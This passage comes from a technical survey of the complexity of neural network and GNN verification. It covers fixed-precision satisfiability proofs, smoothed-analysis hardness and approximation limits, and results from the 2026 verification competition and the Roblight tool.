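with four decimal places. Suppose we want to check that every account with x ≥ 100 gets y₁ ≥ 0.9. The method looks for a counterexample, so it starts with the formula "x ≥ 100 and not y₁ ≥ 0.9", together with the two equations. One successful run makes these guesses:

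1. y₁ = 0.8, which is below 0.9.
2. ReLU(x/125) = 0.8, as the first equation requires.
3. x/125 = 0.8, because ReLU(0.8) = 0.8.
4. x = 100, which satisfies x ≥ 100.
5. agg(x) = 1000 and y₂ = 1, which satisfy the second equation.
6. The account has four neighbours, each with x = 250, so the sum is 1000.

A run fails if it gives an expression two different values. The guesses in a run that does not fail are consistent, so they describe a graph that violates the property. If every run fails, the property holds for all graphs.

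With more rounds, the method checks one branch at a time, like the recursive algorithm for truncated ReLU, so it needs only polynomial memory.

The method uses the activation function only to check whether α(k′) = k for two n-bit numbers, so it works for any function for which an algorithm can make this check in polynomial space. Plain ReLU therefore causes no extra difficulty. With exact arithmetic, the bound on the length of its values grew with each level of the tree, but here every value has n bits. The method also covers functions such as tanh if the format defines how to round them and an algorithm can compute the result, whereas exact arithmetic led to an open question about the exponential function.

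The number of neighbours can be unlimited too. The method then examines them one at a time and keeps a running total for each sum. With m sums of n bits each, the running totals have at most 2ⁿᵐ combinations of values. If a combination occurs twice, the neighbours between the two occurrences can be left out, so at most 2ⁿᵐ neighbours are needed, and a counter for them has only about nm bits.

Sälzer and colleagues also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard with as few as three bits. They adapt the modal formulas from the earlier hardness proof so that no node needs more than two neighbours and every intermediate result stays small. If the degree is unlimited, this version of the proof requires saturation. For example, if sixteen neighbours satisfy φ, four-bit integers that saturate give a count of 7, so the GNN's test for "some neighbour satisfies φ" succeeds, but the test fails with integers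 that wrap around because the count is 0.

Fixed precision therefore removes the difference between truncated and plain ReLU, but the problem is still PSPACE-hard. If the number of rounds is also fixed and the instance includes a degree bound in unary, the graph has polynomial size and the problem is in NP.

### Why global readout leads to NEXPTIME

Global readout gives all nodes the same totals, so an algorithm can no longer examine each branch separately. Chernobrovkin and colleagues prove that satisfiability for quantised GNNs with global readout is NEXPTIME-complete. The upper bound holds for every activation function computable in exponential time, and the lower bound holds even for ReLU. They add to the logic an expression agg∀(ξ), the sum of ξ over all nodes, and again write the width in unary.

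The proof of the upper bound groups the nodes by the values of all expressions in the formula, much as the proof for exact arithmetic grouped them by history. A list of values, one for each expression, is a Hintikka set if it respects the constants, sums, products and activation functions. A formula of size s has at most 2ⁿˢ Hintikka sets. The algorithm checks the values of agg(ξ) and agg∀(ξ) separately because they depend on other nodes.

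For each consistent list H, there are two unknown sets. X_H contains the nodes whose values are those in H, and S_H contains the neighbours of such a node. The sets have to satisfy the following conditions:

- Every node belongs to exactly one X_H.
- If X_H is not empty, adding up ξ over S_H gives the value of agg(ξ) in H.
- Adding up ξ over all nodes gives the value of agg∀(ξ).
- At least one node has values that satisfy the formula.

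One set S_H per list is enough because the GNN ignores incoming edges, so nodes with the same values can share their neighbours.

As an example, take the formula

agg(red) − agg∀(red) ≥ 0

with four-bit whole numbers from −8 to 7, where red is 1 or 0. In exact arithmetic, it holds at a node that points to every red node. Two lists are enough for a graph with three red nodes.

| List | red | agg(red) | agg∀(red) | Difference | Nodes in X_H | Nodes in S_H |
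|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | the 3 red nodes |
| H₂ | 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 | none |

The node in the first row satisfies the formula. If the graph has ten red nodes and a node points to only eight of them, both sums saturate at 7, so their difference is 0 and the formula holds at that node too. In exact arithmetic, the difference would be −2.

The conditions belong to a logic about sets and their sizes. Chernobrovkin and colleagues prove that satisfiability for the quantised version of this logic is in NP. An algorithm guesses the n-bit size of each set that appears in a condition. If the guess is below the saturation limit, the set must have exactly that size. Otherwise, it must have at least as many elements as the limit. The resulting problem about ordinary whole numbers is already known to be in NP. As in the exact case, there are exponentially many conditions,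 so the overall satisfiability problem is in NEXPTIME.

The proof also fixes the order of addition, because the order can change a saturated sum. In the four-bit format, 7 + 1 − 1 is 6, but 7 − 1 + 1 is 7. Chernobrovkin and colleagues assume that each node sorts its neighbours by value before adding. They also replace repeated addition with multiplication, which gives the same result in some fixed-point formats but not in floating point. GNN software may therefore compute slightly different results from the model in the theorem.

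### Tiling an exponentially large torus

The lower bound uses a NEXPTIME-hard tiling problem. A Wang tile is a square with a colour on each side, and touching sides of adjacent tiles must have the same colour. Given a list of tile types and the first n tiles of the bottom row, the problem is to decide whether a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ grid can be tiled. The grid is a torus, so the top row also touches the bottom row and the last column touches the first.

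In the reduction, the graph has one node for each cell, labelled with the cell's two coordinates, written as n binary digits each, and the type of its tile. Because the graph has only one kind of edge, each cell points to two auxiliary nodes, marked "north" and "east", which each point to the next cell in that direction. The formula requires one coordinate to increase by 1 on each move north and the other on each move east, starting again at 0 after 2ⁿ − 1. It also checks that the colours of adjacent tiles match.

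Without further conditions, going north and then east might lead to a different node from going east and then north, and the two nodes could have different tiles even though their coordinates are the same. The formula prevents this by using the readout to require that the graph has at most 2ⁿ · 2ⁿ cells. Every pair of coordinates occurs at least once, since it can be reached from (0, 0) by moving north and east, so under this bound each pair occurs exactly once. A GNN without readout cannot enforce this, because its output stays the same when the graph is unfolded into a tree, which creates several copies of the same cell.

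For n = 10, the torus has 1,048,576 cells, while each label needs only 20 coordinate entries. But the GNN has to count the cells, so the number format needs at least 2n bits. Because the bit width grows with the instance, the proof does not apply to a fixed width of 8 bits. The PSPACE-hardness proof for GNNs without readout does not require the bit width to grow.

### Accuracy at different bit widths

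How far a developer can reduce the bit width depends on how much accuracy the network loses. Chernobrovkin and colleagues tested this for GNNs with readout on random graphs with artificial labels and on a standard dataset of protein interactions. They trained 9,000 models on the random graphs and 80 on the protein data, using eight activation functions, including plain and truncated ReLU, and then quantised the models without retraining them. With 8-bit weights, accuracy generally changed by no more than 1%.

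They also tried widths of 32, 16, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 2 bits on the protein data. Accuracy stayed close to the original models' down to 6 bits, and they report a marked drop only at 5 bits and below. Since the steps from 7 to 6 and from 6 to 5 bits each changed accuracy by less than 3%, most of the loss must occur below 5 bits.

The theorems do not exactly describe the tested models, because they assume one fixed format for the whole computation, while the models' software stored the weights as short whole numbers and kept the values between operations in floating point. High accuracy also does not guarantee that quantisation preserves the answer to a satisfiability question, because accuracy is an average over test data and a single input can change the answer, as x = 3 does in the four-bit network.

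## What worst-case hardness means for verifiers in practice

NP-hardness describes the worst instances of a problem. In the proofs so far, these instances are networks designed to encode a formula or a machine, with exact weights such as 1/2 and −1. A trained network's weights come from a partly random process, so one might hope that a little randomness would remove the hard cases.

Linear programming gives a reason for this hope. The simplex method takes exponential time on some specially designed linear programs. But in 2004, Spielman and Teng used an approach called smoothed analysis to prove that it takes polynomial time on average after small random noise is added to the program's numbers.

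### Noise on every weight

Soltanalian applies smoothed analysis to exact verification of ReLU networks. An adversary chooses a network with weights and biases between −1 and 1, and each weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005. Soltanalian proves that no always-correct verifier has polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every such network, unless NP is contained in BPP.

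BPP is the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every instance. Researchers believe BPP does not contain NP. This assumption is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, because BPP contains P.

The proof needs a network whose answer survives the noise. In the reduction from 3-SAT described earlier, an assignment that fails a single clause misses the target output by only 1, however large the network is. Noise on thousands of weights can hide such a difference. Soltanalian therefore uses four ReLU neurons per clause. If the clause's literals have the values a, b and c, it contributes

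2/3 · [ReLU(a − 1/2) + ReLU(b − 1/2) + ReLU(c − 1/2)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − 1/3)

to the output. Suppose all inputs are 0 or 1 and t literals are true. The first part is then t/3. If t is at least 1, the neuron at the end subtracts (t − 1)/3, which leaves 1/3. If t = 0, both parts are 0.

Fractional inputs never help. If every input is 1/2, for example, each clause contributes −1/6. In general, a fractional value can raise the contribution of a false clause, but the network loses at least as much through the neurons for single literals. Rounding every input to 0 or 1 therefore never lowers the output, so for m clauses the largest output is exactly

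(m − u)/3

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied.

Håstad's theorem shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses. With 600 clauses, the largest output is 200 in the first case and at most 180 in the second, so the verifier must decide whether the output can exceed 190. By Soltanalian's estimate, the noise shifts the output by at most about 5.4 on average, which is less than the margin of 10 on either side of 190. The margin and the average shift both grow in proportion to m, while random fluctuations around the average grow more slowly. The probability that noise changes the answer is therefore at most e^(−m/8).

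A verifier that runs in polynomial expected time on noisy networks would then give a randomised algorithm for 3-SAT. The algorithm builds the network, adds noise and runs the verifier for up to 100 times its expected time. It errs only if the noise changes the answer, the verifier runs out of time or the sampled noise is slightly inaccurate. The probability that any of these happens is less than 1/3.

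Soltanalian also measured how the margin affects the noise a network tolerates, using networks made of copies of one small block. When the margin grew with the number of copies, the tolerated noise stayed almost constant, at 0.00115 for one copy and 0.00113 for 128. When the margin stayed fixed, the tolerated noise fell to 0.0000085.

The result rules out generic weights as a sufficient explanation for why verification might be easy in practice. The noisy networks still encode formulas because the noise is too weak to erase them. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not predict running times for networks trained on a particular kind of data. The theorem also does not rule out polynomial-time algorithms for networks with few inputs, few neurons that can change state, or wide margins from training.

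### Approximate answers

For many applications, an approximation of the largest output or of the size of the smallest harmful change is enough, but approximation can be hard too. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues studied the smallest input change that alters a classifier's decision, measured by the sum of the absolute changes to the input values. They showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find this minimum to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. The factor is about 9 for 10,000 neurons.

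The proof reduces from set cover, the problem of covering a collection of elements with as few of the given sets as possible. The size of the change corresponds to the number of sets.

Soltanalian's formula implies a similar result for the largest output, although the paper does not state it. The largest output is a third of the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy, so approximating one also approximates the other. Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fraction of that maximum number of clauses that exceeds 7/8 by a constant. A random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, so 7/8 is the exact limit for these networks.

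Subtracting a constant from the output removes even this guarantee. If the network subtracts 0.3m, the largest output is m/30 for satisfiable formulas and at most 0 for the other formulas in Håstad's theorem. An algorithm with any finite approximation factor could then tell the two kinds of formula apart. Approximation is also hard for networks of width 4 with a single input, and Soltanalian cites *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, by Froese, Grillo and colleagues, for further hardness results on shallow networks.

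These results limit verifiers that compute only an upper bound on the output. The simplest such method, interval propagation, calculates the range of each neuron separately. In Soltanalian's network, each literal neuron can reach 1/2 and the subtracted neuron can be 0, so the method bounds each clause by 1 and the output by m, although the true maximum is never above m/3. Better methods give tighter bounds, but unless P = NP, the bound from any polynomial-time method must exceed the true maximum by almost a seventh on some of these networks.

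### Branch and bound

A verifier can start with fast bounds and divide the problem only where they are too loose. This strategy is branch and bound. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools in the 2026 competition use it. (Tobias Ladner is not the Richard Ladner who proved the theorem on modal logic.)

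For each neuron, the verifier computes lower and upper limits l and u for the weighted sum z. If both have the same sign, the neuron keeps one state on the whole region, so its state needs no guess. Otherwise the verifier replaces the neuron by two linear bounds,

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. It combines these bounds layer by layer into a bound on the output. If that bound does not settle the question, the verifier picks a neuron that can still change state and treats "active" and "inactive" as separate subproblems. Each case adds a linear condition, which usually tightens the other bounds.

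Consider the network

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1/2) − 2·ReLU(−x − 1/2)

for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and ask whether y can be 3/4 or more. The upper bounds for the first two neurons are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1. The other two neurons subtract at least 0, so y ≤ 1, which does not settle the question.

Now split on the first neuron. If it is active, then x ≥ 0, the second and fourth neurons output 0, and y = x − 2·ReLU(x − 1/2). With λ = 1/2, the remaining neuron outputs at least (x − 1/2)/2, so

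y ≤ x − (x − 1/2) = 1/2.

The inactive case gives the same bound by symmetry, so solving two subproblems is enough to prove that y never reaches 3/4, even though the four neurons have sixteen activation patterns.

In the worst case, the verifier still has to split on every neuron, as the program by Katz and colleagues does. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes λ to tighten the bounds and computes those bounds on a graphics processor. Another tool, NeuralSAT, uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers.

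### The 2026 competition

The competition's main track had 3,373 instances covering 467 networks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), finding 1,182 counterexamples and reporting 1,982 proofs. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters per network | Instances | Solved |
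|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| safeNLP | sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| SAT ReLU | random 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 100 |
| VGGNet16 | image classification | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Traffic signs | image classification | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 36 |

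The ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017 have 300 ReLU neurons each, and so 2³⁰⁰ possible activation patterns. At that time, verifying one property took between seconds and days, and some runs did not finish. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances on the same networks with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance for the largest network in the table but left a fifth of the traffic-sign instances unsolved.

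The SAT ReLU benchmark turns random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks, much as the NP-hardness proof does. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. Four tools solved all 100 instances, so networks from an NP-hard family can be easy to verify at this size.

Two other tools, NNV and n2v, found a satisfying input for each of the 50 satisfiable formulas in this benchmark but did not prove unsatisfiability for any of the other 50. Such a proof has to rule out every input.

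SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never branches, shows a similar difference across the whole track. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Part of the difference may come from hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it. They have no comparable check for a proof, so they count a claim of safety as correct unless another tool provides a valid counterexample. On one image benchmark, the tool ACT claimed to have proved all 200 instances, while the next best tool claimed 123. Readers cannot tell from the results whether ACT's extra claims are true. Figures such as 94% therefore depend partly on trust in the tools. One long-term goal that Ladner and colleagues name is to have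 tools produce proofs that a separate program can check.

The competition also limits running times, and proposers choose instances they expect tools to attempt. A larger test avoids this selection. α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 images for each of six image classifiers trained to be verifiably robust, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (5%) ran out of time.

The rate varied from 1.3% to 14.3%. In one pair of networks, it was 6.6% for the narrower network and 14.3% for the wider one. In another pair, tested with a larger allowed change to the image, width made almost no difference. For the competition, the proposer chose 60 of these checks across all levels of difficulty, including some that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

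### Deleting edges from a known graph

*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) presents Roblight, a verification tool for GNNs. Given a known graph with fixed labels, Roblight checks whether an attacker can change a node's class by altering a limited number of edges. This problem is NP-complete even for a fixed GNN.

Roblight branches on edges instead of neurons. At the start, every edge that the attacker may change is undecided. Roblight runs the GNN on the graph closest to the original to check whether it is a counterexample, then computes bounds that hold for every way of deciding the edges. Both steps take polynomial time. If neither gives an answer, Roblight picks an undecided edge and tries it as both present and absent. Once every edge is decided, running the GNN gives the exact answer.

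The tests used GNNs with four rounds and allowed up to 1, 2, 5 or 10 deletions. Each combination of a node and a deletion limit was one instance, with a time limit of 300 seconds. The table compares Roblight with GNNev, which translates the problem into a mixed-integer program and solves it with Gurobi, a commercial solver. The GNNs use sum aggregation, and the times are averages over solved instances.

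| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Instances | Roblight solved | Roblight time | GNNev solved | GNNev time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 10,832 | 10,826 | 0.22 s | 8,122 | 23.27 s |
| CiteSeer | 3,312 | 4,715 | 13,248 | 13,228 | 0.13 s | 12,367 | 15.20 s |
| Cornell | 183 | 298 | 732 | 732 | 0.01 s | 675 | 14.39 s |
| Texas | 183 | 325 | 732 | 732 | 0.01 s | 655 | 10.42 s |
| Wisconsin | 251 | 515 | 1,004 | 1,001 | 0.30 s | 853 | 22.11 s |

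Roblight solved 99.9% of all instances and GNNev 85%. On Cora, Roblight also determined how many deletions each node's class withstands for all but 17 nodes. For 580 nodes, a single deletion can change the class, while for 1,447 others no set of deletions can.

These graphs are easier for verifiers than their size suggests, because edges far from a node do not affect its class. If every node received messages from two others, four rounds would involve 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 edges. Deleting at most ten of them gives about 53 million possible graphs. For any fixed limit on the number of deletions, checking every possible graph takes polynomial time, so the problem can be NP-complete only if the limit grows with the instance.

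Lu and colleagues also measured the size of the search, writing the number of recursive calls with F undecided edges as 2^(ρ(F + 1)). An exhaustive search has ρ close to 1. On Cora with sum aggregation, the average was ρ = 0.29. For 20 edges this gives about 70 calls instead of two million, but the growth is still exponential. With 100 edges and the same ρ, Roblight would need about 660 million calls, which would take nearly an hour at its measured speed. The average ρ may be optimistic, since it comes from instances that even slower versions of Roblight could solve.

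Classifying whole graphs is harder for Roblight, because the final sum over all nodes makes every edge relevant.

### Searching for an unknown graph

Chernobrovkin and colleagues tested a different problem, in which the graph is unknown but has at most N nodes. Their prototype translates a trained GNN into a C program and passes it to ESBMC, a model checker that converts programs into logical formulas. They report that running time rose dramatically from one node to two. Each additional node adds unknown labels, sums and activation states that the solver must consider together.

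The prototype is presented as a baseline with a simple encoding, so the result does not show that two nodes are near the limit of what is possible.

This problem and Roblight's are both NP-complete, yet one tool works on a graph with 3,312 nodes and the other struggles with two nodes. A complexity class describes how the worst case grows over an infinite family of instances. It does not indicate at what size the growth becomes a problem or whether the instances engineers care about are among the worst, and it ignores constant factors. Switching off all of Roblight's optimisations raised its average time on a set of Cora instances from 0.002 to 5.1 seconds, although both versions take exponential time in the worst case.

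The complexity class does help in choosing a method. Because Roblight's problem is in NP, it has a polynomial-size translation into mixed-integer programming, and GNNev can use a general solver. For GNNs on graphs of any size, PSPACE-hardness rules out such a translation unless NP equals PSPACE. Chernobrovkin and colleagues leave to future research a practical procedure that works without a bound on the number of nodes. In the undecidable cases, a tool that never gives a wrong answer must run forever or stop without an answer on some instances.
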